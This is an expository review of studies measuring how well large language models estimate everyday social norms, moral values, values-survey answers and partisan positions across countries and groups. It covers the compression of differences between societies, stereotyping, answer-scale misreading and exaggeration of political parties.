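The compression also persisted when the wording changed. On a subset of 30 scenes, the researchers tried asking directly how appropriate the behaviour is in the named society, and also tried a scale from 0 to 100. The size ratio stayed between 0.41 and 0.55. However, the ratio depends on which societies and scenes are included. It was between 0.53 and 0.68 for 26 societies and 120 scenes that an older survey had also covered, so "half" describes this collection of societies and is not a constant of language models. For 7% to 17% of scenes, depending on the model, there was no compression, and the estimates differed between societies at least as much as people's answers did.

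Within a single society, models spread their ratings across the 150 scenes 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did (bottom row of the table), exaggerating differences such as that between laughing at a party and laughing at a funeral. Avoiding extreme numbers therefore can't explain why they understate the differences between societies such as Brazil and Japan. If we rescaled GPT-5's ratings so that their spread across scenes matched people's, its differences between societies would be only about a third of their real size (0.49 divided by 1.58, a rough figure because both numbers are averages).

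Eriksson and colleagues leave open three explanations for the compression: the models may know little about particular societies, they may know more than the prompt brings out, or they may be bad at turning what they know into numbers. Prompts in local languages reduced the compression but did not remove it.

### Kissing, cursing and the newspaper

Pattern accuracy varied widely between behaviours. GPT-5's was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing. It was 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models' accuracy varied across behaviours in much the same way, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 between any two models.

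Eriksson and colleagues used another survey question to find out what the easy behaviours have in common. It asked participants whether somebody who disapproved of a scene would mainly see the behaviour as vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking sense. The models ranked societies better on scenes with a larger share of "vulgar" answers, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies actually differ on each scene (partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.54). The share of "inconsiderate" answers had almost no relation to accuracy, and the share of "lacks sense" answers had a weakly negative one.

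They tentatively suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity. Travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, but few writers have had reason to compare how countries view reading a newspaper at work. This fits the earlier suspicion that a model's knowledge of norms depends on what people write about. The evidence is thin in one respect, because the 150 scenes contain only 15 behaviours and vulgarity depends mostly on the behaviour.

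Models might instead know only which countries are liberal and which are traditional. In their 2025 paper on the survey, Eriksson and colleagues placed societies on a single dimension, from Ethiopia to Sweden, according to how far people put care and liberty before loyalty, authority and purity. Societies towards Sweden's end were more permissive in general, particularly about vulgar behaviour, but relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour. A model with only this general knowledge of countries would therefore rank them quite well on kissing, but worse on arguing or shouting, where the liberal-traditional distinction predicts norms less reliably. If this is what happens, high accuracy on kissing reflects a useful stereotype about countries and little knowledge of kissing norms. Comparing societies close together on the dimension would be a good test, because the stereotype wouldn't help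 distinguish them.

Models are similarly uneven at estimating how norms change. For 26 societies, Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the estimated change with the change between the two surveys. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have been right for 56% of the scenes, and only Gemini did better, at 65%. Estimated and measured changes correlated at 0.24 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for Claude. Both correlations fell to about zero without the ten scenes about listening to music on headphones, so these two models seem to have captured little beyond headphones becoming acceptable.

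### Are the models better on richer countries?

Studies commonly find that models describe Western populations more accurately than others. *EvalMORAAL* (2025), for example, compared 20 models with values surveys and found an average correlation of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. The study of everyday norms at first seems to show the same pattern. After the researchers removed each society's average offset (how far a model was too strict or too lenient overall), the remaining error was smaller in more developed societies. This error correlated strongly with the United Nations' Human Development Index, with coefficients from −0.52 to −0.77.

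Most of that gradient disappeared when Eriksson and colleagues also accounted for how unusual a society's norms are compared with the world average and how widely its people's ratings spread across scenes, from clearly fine to clearly unacceptable. With both in the analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in development went with a change in error of −0.17 to +0.15 standard deviations, depending on the model. The same increase in the spread of ratings went with a fall in error of 0.59 to 0.75 standard deviations.

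The second property probably matters because the models spread their ratings of scenes too widely. If a model gave all 90 societies an identical, widely spread set of ratings, its errors would be smallest where people's ratings are also widely spread, which tends to be in developed societies. Its errors would be smaller for Norway than for Benin, even if it had no information about either. Development and spread are closely related (a correlation of 0.71), so the analysis cannot cleanly separate their effects, and some real advantage for developed societies may remain.

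A further result in the study's supplement supports this. For each society, the researchers calculated how much of the deviation of its norms from the world average a model reproduced. GPT-5 reproduced about 25% of it for Western societies, 25% for African ones, 28% for Latin American ones and 38% for Asian ones. The margins of error overlap, so this isn't good evidence that models capture Asian norms best, but there is also no sign that they capture the distinctive norms of Western societies best.

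Whether GPT-5.4 is more accurate about the West than about other regions depends on how error is measured. Its average error was nearly the same in all four regions, between 0.91 and 0.94 points. However, it rated everyday behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.64 points on average. After this offset was removed, its error was lowest for the West, at 0.66 points, compared with 0.81 for Africa. The strictness had hidden its fairly accurate ratings of which scenes people in the West find less acceptable than others. Someone who asks a model whether a particular act is acceptable in Denmark gets an answer that includes this strictness.

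### Better than most Americans at predicting Americans

These poor results contrast with the same group's 2026 article, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, which found that models estimate American norms more accurately than most participants do, as Eriksson and colleagues recount.

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans each rate 50 of 555 scenes from 0 to 9. They asked models to estimate the average American rating of every scene, then counted how many participants' own ratings were further from the average than each model's estimates. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average than every participant's ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 96% of participants, even with their estimates rounded to whole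 numbers like the participants' ratings.

The comparison favours the models because they had to guess the average rating, while the participants gave their own opinions. An American who knows what other Americans think about phones on buses, but minds them less herself, scores worse as a result. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but reply that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting a shared standard, so each rating is also an estimate. This argument has some merit, but Bursztyn and colleagues' study of Saudi husbands shows how far people's own views can differ from their estimates of everyone else's. A fairer comparison would pay people to guess the average too.

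The models also tended to make the same errors. Americans rated reading in church 6.4 out of 9, probably because they thought of hymns and scripture, while GPT-4.5 gave it 2.7, as if the reading had nothing to do with the service. All four models rated kissing at the movies 1.5 to 3 points more acceptable than Americans did. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the models were misled by films and books, where couples kiss in cinemas without bothering anyone. Models can therefore misjudge how acceptable kissing is within a single society, even though it is the behaviour on which they rank societies most accurately.

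Models can judge everyday norms well in America and still fail to capture how norms differ between societies, because the two tasks involve different kinds of variation. In the 2025 survey, Eriksson and colleagues found that norms vary far more from scene to scene than from society to society. A model that judges scenes well will therefore look accurate in nearly any country, even if it doesn't know where Turkey's norms differ from Mexico's.

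The 90-society study also compared the models with individual respondents, and the models did much less well in this comparison. Averaged over societies, GPT-5.4 came closer to the local average than 46% of respondents, GPT-5 than 55%, Gemini than 58% and Claude Opus 4.6 than 82%. Results varied widely between societies, with GPT-5 closer than 94% of respondents in one and 5% in another. Claude did best on this measure but had the lowest pattern accuracy of the four. Evidently, a model can judge scenes well, and come closer to the local average than most locals do, while being the worst at predicting how those locals differ from people elsewhere.

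### What models assume when nobody names a society

The models' default profile is closer to the profile they produce for the United States than to real Americans' answers. Eriksson and colleagues checked whether the default resembles the models' American profile just because that profile is close to the average country's. This was not the reason, since among the 90 national profiles that each model produced, the American one ranked between 40th and 81st in closeness to the average of the others. The profiles for Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also near the default, and for Claude, Australia's was the closest by a very small margin.

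The models' strictness may partly explain why real Americans' ratings fit the default profile less well. The models rate behaviour as less acceptable than people do in the average society, and a default profile with the same bias would be closer to strict populations and further from permissive ones. The default reflects America as the model describes it, including the model's errors. This hardly matters for a user in Lagos, to whom either version is foreign, but it means the default may not fit a user in Ohio well, even though it is meant to be American.

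### Moral values in 48 countries

Everyday scenes are one test of what models know about societies. Another is moral concern, on which the psychologist Aliah Zewail and three co-authors published *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They used a questionnaire about six values:

- care, or compassion
- equality
- proportionality, meaning rewards according to merit
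- loyalty to one's group
- authority, or respect for leaders and traditions
- purity, which involves sanctity and avoiding degradation

*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate statements from 1 to 5. They asked each question ten times and compared the answers with ratings from 90,802 people in those countries. They also ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google.

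The models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail says the models portray less Western nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are". The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Dolan reports that the models tended to overestimate how much people in Western nations value care and authority, and to underestimate how much people in most nations, particularly less Western ones, value equality and purity. The same regional pattern appeared with a second questionnaire, which was built on a different theory of morality and covered 63 countries, and with prompts in local languages.

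The title calls this stereotyping, which fits one established sense of the word. Psychologists use the term "valence inaccuracy" when people overestimate a good trait in groups like their own and underestimate it in other groups. The error here follows that pattern, if we treat Western societies as something like the in-group of a model trained mostly on Western text.

But a model can overestimate a Western country's score and underestimate another country's without exaggerating the difference between them. Suppose Americans really average 3.5 and Nigerians 4.0, and a model puts both at 3.75. Its errors erase the difference. If Americans instead average 4.0 and Nigerians 3.5, and the model estimates 4.2 and 3.3, errors in the same directions widen the gap. We need to know which country really scores higher before we can say whether a model exaggerated, compressed or reversed the difference.

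For purity, compression seems the more likely explanation. The popular caricature of a devout country has people obsessed with sanctity and sin, so a model that had absorbed it would overestimate how much people there value purity. These models underestimate it. If purity is one of the things that set such countries apart, the models are understating a difference that a caricature would exaggerate, so their error could be called a stereotype but not a caricature.

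Some of the error may also reflect rating habits, since a country whose respondents readily pick high numbers will score higher on all six values. Subtracting each country's average over the six values, much as Eriksson and colleagues subtracted each society's offset, would leave the more interesting question of which values a model predicts people there put first.

Mohammad Atari, a co-author, told Dolan that AI systems can reproduce the distorted views people already hold of other groups. Comparing the models' answers with people's own answers shows that the models' views are distorted. To show that people share this distortion, researchers would also need Americans' and Nigerians' guesses about each other, like the guesses about liberals and conservatives that Bordalo and colleagues studied.

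The models in this study are older than all four in the study of everyday norms, so the exact errors may not carry over to current systems. The broader weakness did persist in the newer four, although there it showed up mainly as differences that were too small and in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-5 in either respect before the noise corrections. (Even these are no longer the latest models. Eriksson and colleagues used GPT-6 to help review their manuscript.)

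### Did the surveys ask the right people?

Both studies rely on people whom researchers could reach, mostly online, so it is unclear whether the models are wrong about Indonesians in general or only about those who fill in web surveys.

For everyday norms, the worry is that student respondents skew the comparison. As noted above, asking GPT-5 about university students barely improved its pattern accuracy. This reply is stronger because GPT-5 did change its answers. For the average scene, its estimates for students and for people in general correlated at only 0.73 across societies, whereas real students' averages hardly differ from everyone's. GPT-5 evidently has ideas about how students differ from their compatriots, but those ideas are of little use. In the survey itself, Eriksson and colleagues found that students and non-students hardly differed in whether they put care and liberty before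 loyalty and purity.

People who answer online surveys may be more educated and more connected to the rest of the world, which is the objection to the study of moral values. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) reports the same regional pattern, with the Middle East faring worst, but its summary can't settle the matter because it draws on the same 90,802 people. According to Dolan, the researchers adjusted the data to match each country's mix of ages and sexes and collected new answers from 4,666 people in nine countries, using translated questionnaires. The adjustment can't correct for education or internet access. Still, if online samples are more cosmopolitan than their countries, they should resemble one another more than whole populations do. The real differences between countries would then be larger than the surveys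 show, and if models understate those differences, they would do so by more than the surveys suggest.

Inattentive answers are harder to deal with. The survey of everyday norms included a trick question to catch people who weren't reading, and only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed. The pass rate also varied widely between societies. People who click at random pull every average towards the middle of the scale. If everyone who failed had clicked at random, a perfect model's ratings would have been spread across scenes about 1.6 times as widely as the human averages, slightly more than the real models' ratings were. Many of those who failed surely read the scenes and only missed the trick question, so this is an upper limit. But if attention varies by society, some of the measured differences between societies reflect how carefully people answered. Splitting respondents into halves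 does not remove these differences, because both halves contain careless answers, and no model could be expected to predict them from knowledge of norms.

The 2025 paper's conclusions about how norms vary held up when Eriksson and colleagues kept only the 15,599 people who passed. Scoring the models against the same people would show how much of the compression, and how much of the apparent exaggeration between scenes, comes from the models.

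## How do models' answers compare with values surveys?

The studies of everyday norms and moral concern relied largely on students and web users, but the big values surveys have better samples. The World Values Survey interviews representative samples of national populations and has covered 120 countries and territories, which contain over 90% of the world's people. The European Social Survey also uses random sampling, and its eleventh round covers 30 countries. Both cover people's beliefs, values and trust. Some questions concern norms directly, such as whether abortion can ever be justified, but others don't, such as how happy someone is. Comparing a model's answers with these surveys therefore tests whether the model has learned a community's general outlook, which is related to its norms but not the same thing.

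### Ten questions and a map

Much of the research condenses the surveys into a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It uses ten measures: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, and two indices of priorities for society and for raising children. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the ten measures on which people differ most, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

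The first sum gives the horizontal axis, from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as tolerance and gender equality). The second gives the vertical axis, from traditional values (religion, family and authority) to secular values. A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores. The two axes account for only 39% of the variation in answers, so two countries can be close together on the map and still differ on particular questions.

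Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on this map among 107 countries and territories. They told each model to answer a survey as "an average human being", using ten variants of the prompt for all but the oldest model. The answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Because the prompt assigns a role, this is not strictly a default profile. Still, being so close to Finland is an odd result for a model asked to answer as an average human being, since few people are Finnish.

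Tao and colleagues then told the models that they were born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance between the model's answers and the country's real position from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The answers moved closer for 71% of countries with GPT-4o and for up to 81% with the other models.

Telling GPT-4o to answer as a Finn increased the distance between its answers and Finland's survey results from 0.20, a near-exact match, to 2.43. Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra show the same pattern. Exaggerating whatever sets Finns apart would produce this pattern, but the published distances alone cannot show whether the answers became too Finnish or wrong in some other way, because they don't indicate direction.

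Newer models have similar trouble with countries where people's answers are close to the models' defaults. For *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country. Naming the country helped most for places such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States. For those last three, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B matched people's answers less closely when the country was named than when it wasn't.

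The study also separates what a model predicts about a community from how it answers as a member. When the prompt named no country, GPT-5.4's answers were 0.34 away from people's on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the model to answer as if it came from the country reduced the distance by 0.03, and asking how someone from the country would answer reduced it by 0.07. Prediction also reduced the distance more than role play did for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, while the two worked equally well for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These reductions look small partly because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with the whole spread of people's answers, so the distance can't reach zero when people disagree.

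### Stopping short of the target

The distances Tao and colleagues measured don't show whether a model goes too far or not far enough. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) mapped the answers themselves in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. When Google's Gemma 4 31B answered as a "typical human", its answers fell within the map's Catholic European zone. When the prompt named a country, the answers were compressed, moving towards that country's position but consistently stopping short of it.

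The choice of countries makes this result more likely. Apart from the United Kingdom, the researchers picked nine countries from the outer edge of the map, including Sweden, Japan, Ghana and Jordan. A model whose guesses stay near the middle will usually understate how extreme these countries are. Exaggeration would be easier to detect in countries nearer the middle.

The answers were also far too alike. Abels and colleagues simulated 2,000 respondents for each kind of prompt, and many had exactly the same position on the map, while real respondents from one country are scattered widely across it.

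As a remedy, they build personas from real survey respondents. To simulate Moldova, they turn each Moldovan respondent's answers to the ten map questions into short sentences beginning with "You". The model then answers 35 other survey questions as that person, and the researchers average the results over many such people. Across 12 models, these "value personas" usually predicted national averages better than the country's name or a demographic profile, such as age and education. The gains were largest for countries that training data tend to under-represent, such as Ghana. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) found that nine open models simulated the answers of richer, more technologically advanced countries more accurately, though accuracy typically varied between countries by only 3% to 5% of its average.

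The knowledge of Ghana in the value personas comes from the Ghanaians whose answers went into the prompt, so the personas do not show that the models know more about Ghana than they seemed to. The model supplies the links between values, and some of those links are easy to predict. For example, a person who answered that God is very important to her will probably also say that religion is.

The model could infer a whole conservative outlook from a sentence stating only that the person opposed homosexuality. Predictions improved when the researchers worded the sentences to block such inferences. Evidently the models overestimate how consistent people's views are.

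Even with value personas, the answers varied too little, so Abels and colleagues added a correction. Raising the temperature spreads a model's probabilities over more options, but it also tends to drag the average towards the middle of the scale. They therefore use

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to option $k$, $r_k$ is that option's number on the scale, $T$ is the temperature and $q_k$ is the corrected probability. They choose β so that the average stays where it was. Suppose a model gives the four options of a question probabilities of 10%, 80%, 8% and 2%, an average of 2.02. A temperature of 3 changes them to 22%, 44%, 21% and 13%, and the average rises to 2.24. The second factor then shifts them to 30%, 46%, 16% and 8%, with the average back at 2.02.

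The researchers set the temperature for each question using people's answers to the other questions, and the corrected answers varied about as much as people's. But the extra disagreement comes from a formula fitted to survey data, so it does not show that the model has learned how divided Ghanaians are.

### Smaller gaps that look larger

An early study of personality shows that a narrow spread can be misleading. In August 2023, Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak had GPT-4 fill in a ten-item questionnaire 1,000 times as an American adult in English and 1,000 times as a South Korean adult in Korean (*Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, 2025). In the human data, Americans score higher than Koreans on all five traits, and GPT-4 reproduced the direction of all five differences.

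The table compares the gaps between the two countries, first in points on the 2-to-14 scale and then in standard deviations.

| | People, points | GPT-4, points | People, SDs | GPT-4, SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
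| Openness to experience | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 understates the difference between Americans and Koreans on four of five traits when it is measured in points, but overstates it on four of five when it is measured in standard deviations. In conscientiousness, the gap between the countries shrank by more than a quarter, but the spread within each country shrank much more, from at least 2.3 points to less than 1. Simulated Americans and Koreans are therefore closer together on average than real ones, but easier to tell apart. The answers varied too little even though the researchers had set the temperature to its maximum.

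Getting all five directions right is also weaker evidence than it seems. Koreans scored lower on every trait, so a model that simply gave Koreans lower self-ratings on everything would have done the same. Part of the gap also depended on the questionnaire's language. When GPT-4 answered as both nationalities in English, the difference in conscientiousness fell from 1.00 to 0.14.

### What a country's name adds

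A model told that somebody is a 52-year-old married German woman with a middling income might match German answers because it has learned about Germany, or because it has learned how people of that age and income think. Wang used the European Social Survey to separate these explanations. The study described 685 respondents from each of 30 countries to two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, and asked the models 42 of the survey's questions on the respondents' behalf. Unless otherwise stated, the results below are for Qwen speaking as the respondent.

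Wang calculated the main measure, pattern accuracy, for each question and took the median. With only gender, age and year of birth in the prompt, the median was −0.03, or about zero. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52, and the name alone also gave 0.52. The full profile of 20 facts, including education, income, politics and household, did no better, at 0.44. Information about household income lowered accuracy even on questions about income.

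Wang also replaced the country in every respondent's profile with a wrong one. On questions whose numbers run in the same direction as their wording, accuracy for the respondents' real country was 0.34, compared with 0.40 when the same profiles named no country. The model was therefore reacting to the particular country named. But its answers didn't match that country much better than the real one, presumably because the other facts in the profiles still suggested the real country. A simple classifier could identify the real country from profiles that didn't name it 29% of the time, compared with 3% by guessing.

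From the name, the model got little more than a rough order of countries. With the full profile, the size ratio was 0.28, so the model made countries look far more similar than they are. Eriksson and colleagues found weaker compression for everyday norms, with a ratio of roughly one half, but their models were much larger and their questions were different.

Within a country, the model could hardly predict how one person's answers would differ from another's. The average correlation between simulated and real answers was about 0.03, whether Qwen spoke as the respondent or predicted what the respondent would say. People's backgrounds are a poor guide to their opinions in any case, but an ordinary regression on age, gender, education, income and political leaning reached 0.21. When Wang ran the simulation again, 95% of the variation among simulated people from the same country turned out to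 be random.

Wang compared the model's answers with estimates made by averaging the survey results of each country's neighbours. These estimates had a median pattern accuracy of 0.55, about as good as the model's when it was given only the country's name. Their typical error was 5.6% of the scale, compared with 18% for the model with full profiles, and they were closer on 41 of the 42 questions. The estimates had an advantage, since they used real answers to the same questions. Most of the model's error was a constant shift on each question. By Wang's most favourable calculation, removing that shift would leave an error of about 6.4%, still slightly worse than the neighbours' average.

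### Rankings that run backwards

On 11 of the 42 questions, the model's ranking of the countries correlated negatively with the survey's. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, where the model's answers generally presented Europe's most tolerant countries as its least tolerant.

Wang found a more mundane explanation in the answer scales. On ten of the 11 reversed questions, 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement. Human respondents see a card with these labels, but the model got only "Scale: 1-5". If it took 5 to mean strong agreement, it would give tolerant countries high numbers and get the order exactly backwards.

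To test this, Wang reran 22 of the questions with and without words at the ends of the scale, and with and without the country's name. When the scale had only numbers, naming the country improved the ranking on ordinary questions and worsened it on reversed ones. When the ends were labelled, naming the country helped on all the ordinary questions and on 8 of the 10 reversed ones in the main comparison. With the full profile, labels raised the median pattern accuracy on the 22 questions from 0.32 to 0.65. Llama showed the same effect.

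A correlation of −0.82 is therefore evidence that the model associates the right countries with tolerance, because it contains as much information about their order as +0.82 would. In other studies, results from questions whose scales run in opposite directions could cancel out, and a model that only misread the direction of some scales would appear to lack these associations. Some summaries can also hide the problem completely. Wang's single correlation across all countries and questions was 0.82, mostly because scales of different lengths produce different numbers.

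Not every survey comparison has this problem. Tao and colleagues specified that 1 meant "Very happy", and Abels and colleagues labelled the points of their scales. Both still found Western-leaning answers, so misread scales can't fully explain that finding. Larger models may also be better at guessing which way a scale runs, but Wang did not test this.

Other details of wording also matter. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the map exercise with 12 models, using prompts in neutral, friendly and combative tones. Every model that could be placed fell in the self-expressive half of the map, including three Qwen models from China. But a change of tone moved one model by 2.4 map units, and GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini were about 3 units apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of how justifiable homosexuality is in 25 of 29 rewordings.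 Two models could not be placed because one refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion and the other refused to answer about national pride.

Nguyen and Ahmad calculated that in 42% of cases, chance and wording moved a model's answer to a question by more than the models typically differed from one another. This is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is "Dutch" and another "Swiss". It is a weaker objection to the Western lean the models share, because when models agree closely, even small shifts in one model's answers could exceed the differences between models.

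A model's answers to a questionnaire can also differ from what it writes in other contexts. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that surveys rely on the assumption that people's answers reflect how they behave, which is not guaranteed for a language model. A model may endorse sharing the housework when asked and still write stories in which the wife does all of it.

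### Knowledge or stereotype?

According to Wang, the model draws a country-level assumption from a country's name, a single expectation that it doesn't revise in light of facts about the respondent. Agreement with national averages doesn't show whether that expectation reflects people's attitudes or only the country's reputation. Someone who has only heard that Scandinavians trust the police will rank the same countries highest on trust in the police as someone who has read the European Social Survey.

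*The Culture Within* (2026) compared the distances between 43 countries in models' internal representations with the distances between them in the World Values Survey. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.52, depending on the model, compared with 0.25 for geographical distance alone. The models hold some information about which countries have similar values, but, as with the models' answers, reasonably accurate stereotypes would produce the same pattern.

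Niszczota and colleagues argue that GPT-4's results are unlikely to come from stereotypes, because Terracciano and colleagues found that national stereotypes are usually wrong. This argument is somewhat persuasive for personality, but less so for religion or trust in government, where a country's reputation may rest on things outsiders can see, such as full churches or corruption trials.

Wang cautiously suggests that the model learned what people say publicly about a country but not what residents report about themselves. The model did well on trust in the police, parliament and courts, and badly on health, household income and safety after dark. But those last three were also among the questions with reversed scales, so they are poor evidence for the idea.

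Trust in institutions is more informative because the studies disagree about it. It was among the easiest topics for Wang's model and among the hardest for Wedgwood and colleagues' models. This may be because nearly all of Wang's countries were European. A model that applied the rule that people in rich, well-run countries trust their institutions might do well within Europe, but it would go wrong on China, where people report very high trust. GPT-5.4 did miss this, and it also predicted much higher trust among Indians than they reported. This pattern suggests that the models rely more on a rule of thumb than on knowledge of each country.

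The most useful cases are countries whose reputation differs from their survey answers. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' responses to personal dilemmas in ten countries with the World Values Survey. The models' responses were generally more individualist than the survey answers, especially for Nigeria. Japan was the only country where they were more collectivist, which fits the traditional image of the Japanese rather than their current survey answers.

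The models' answers look like a stereotype of Japan, but they may be less wrong than they appear. Heine and colleagues argued that rating scales hide East Asian collectivism. If they are right, the traditional image of Japan as collectivist may be closer to the truth than the survey is.

A cleaner test would use a topic such as climate action, on which researchers have measured both what people think and what they believe others think. People in most countries underestimate how many of their compatriots would give money for climate action. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked models to predict these mistaken beliefs in 125 countries. The best estimates correlated with the survey at 0.77 and were off by about 5 percentage points, roughly as good as an ordinary statistical model. The models can therefore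 describe a misperception when asked for one. Researchers could next give them only a country's name and ask how many people there would really contribute. If the answers were closer to what people believe about each other than to what they say about themselves, the models would have learned the country's reputation rather than its people's own views.

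## When do models exaggerate a group?

Comparisons between countries have mostly found compression, but studies of groups within the United States more often find exaggeration. The clearest case is the two main political parties. Jeoung and colleagues asked six models to place the Republican and Democratic parties on ten issues, such as health insurance, defence spending and abortion, using questions from a long-running American election survey. The models also filled in a 30-item moral questionnaire for each party. The researchers then compared the models' average answers with those of voters who identified with each party.

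The table gives γ, the strength of exaggeration, averaged over topics. An accurate answer has a γ of zero. The human predictors are survey respondents who said where they thought the parties stood.

| | γ, political issues | γ, moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Human predictors | 0.44 | no data |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
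| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |

On political issues, every model exaggerated more than the human predictors. Results on the moral questionnaire were less consistent, since Llama 2 was about right on average and Llama 3 had a negative γ. One exception among the political issues was the rights of people accused of crimes, where Llama 2 placed both parties at exactly 4 although their voters differed by half a point.

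These values of γ use only the Republican averages, but the gap between the parties was exaggerated too. On the nine issues with a seven-point scale, Republican and Democratic voters were 1.1 points apart on average. The human predictors put them 1.5 points apart, Llama 2 put them 2.2 points apart and GPT-3.5 put them 3.7 points apart. The human predictors widened the gap by about a third, while GPT-3.5 more than tripled it. Most of GPT-4's error was in the Democratic averages, which γ leaves out. In a side experiment on temperature, it placed Democrats about one and a half points too far towards their end of the scale, and Republicans about half a point too far towards theirs.

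### Parties are not their voters

This study compares where voters placed themselves with where models placed a party. The two parties' leaders and platforms may be further apart than their voters are, so a model that puts the Republican Party at 6 when its voters average 5 could be right about the party. The human predictors are a fairer baseline because they answered the same question as the models. Compared with them, GPT-3.5 still more than doubled the gap.

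Even this baseline has weaknesses. Some respondents don't know where the parties stand and may pick the middle of the scale, which pulls the human averages closer together. The data also pool interviews from a survey that ran from 1948 to 2020, while the models were given no date. If the parties have moved apart over the decades, a model that describes the recent parties correctly will appear to exaggerate. Comparing the models only with recent respondents would remove this problem.

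Jeoung and colleagues also tested three prompts meant to reduce exaggeration. In one, they explained the tendency to overweight whatever distinguishes a group. In another, they asked the model for reasons, and in the last, they showed it its first answer along with the explanation and asked for a revision. They scored these prompts with a different measure, κ (kappa). To calculate it, they found the answer that most distinguished the model's Republicans from its Democrats, worked out how many times more often the model gave it for Republicans than for Democrats, and divided that ratio by the share of real Republicans who chose it. GPT-4's average κ on political issues fell from 115 to between 25 and 33. Qwen2.5's hardly changed, and Llama 3's worsened from 11 to 17 with the explanation.

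GPT-4's improvement may be an artefact of the number of answers collected. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added one to every count. If a model gives an answer 20 times out of 20 for Republicans and never for Democrats, the ratio is 21 to 1. If the same model answers only five times, the ratio is 6 to 1, which makes κ lower by a factor of 3.5. On four of the ten issues, GPT-4's κ fell by exactly that factor, both with the explanation and with the request for reasons. This would happen if the researchers had collected five answers instead of twenty with the new prompts and GPT-4's answers had stayed the same. The ratio also ignores how far apart the answers are. A model that always answers 3 for Democrats and 4 for Republicans gets the same 21 to 1 as a model that always answers 1 and 7. Comparing the gap between the parties with and without a warning would be a better test of whether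 warnings work.

### Do newer models still do it?

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, but exaggerated partisans also appear in more recent work. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered six questions about green consumption and guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Chatbots assigned to represent each party gave more extreme answers than real partisans did. Even so, the Republican bot's answers were much closer to those of real Republicans than the Democrats' guesses were, so the bot could still correct Democrats' more exaggerated view of Republicans.

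In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama 3 models answered survey questions as people with given backgrounds. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Larger models were no better. When the models gave single answers to the American questions, the share of variation explained exceeded the human figure by a median of 8 percentage points for Sonnet and 3 for the small Llama 3.1-8B.

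The median excess is weaker evidence than the result about banks. The human percentages come from the full surveys, whereas each model answered for only about 100 respondents per question. In a small sample, groups differ by luck. With $k$ groups and $n$ people, chance alone makes group membership explain about

$$\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

of the variation. For seven groups and 100 people this is 6%, which is about the size of the median excess. Luck can't turn 1.5% into 67%, however.

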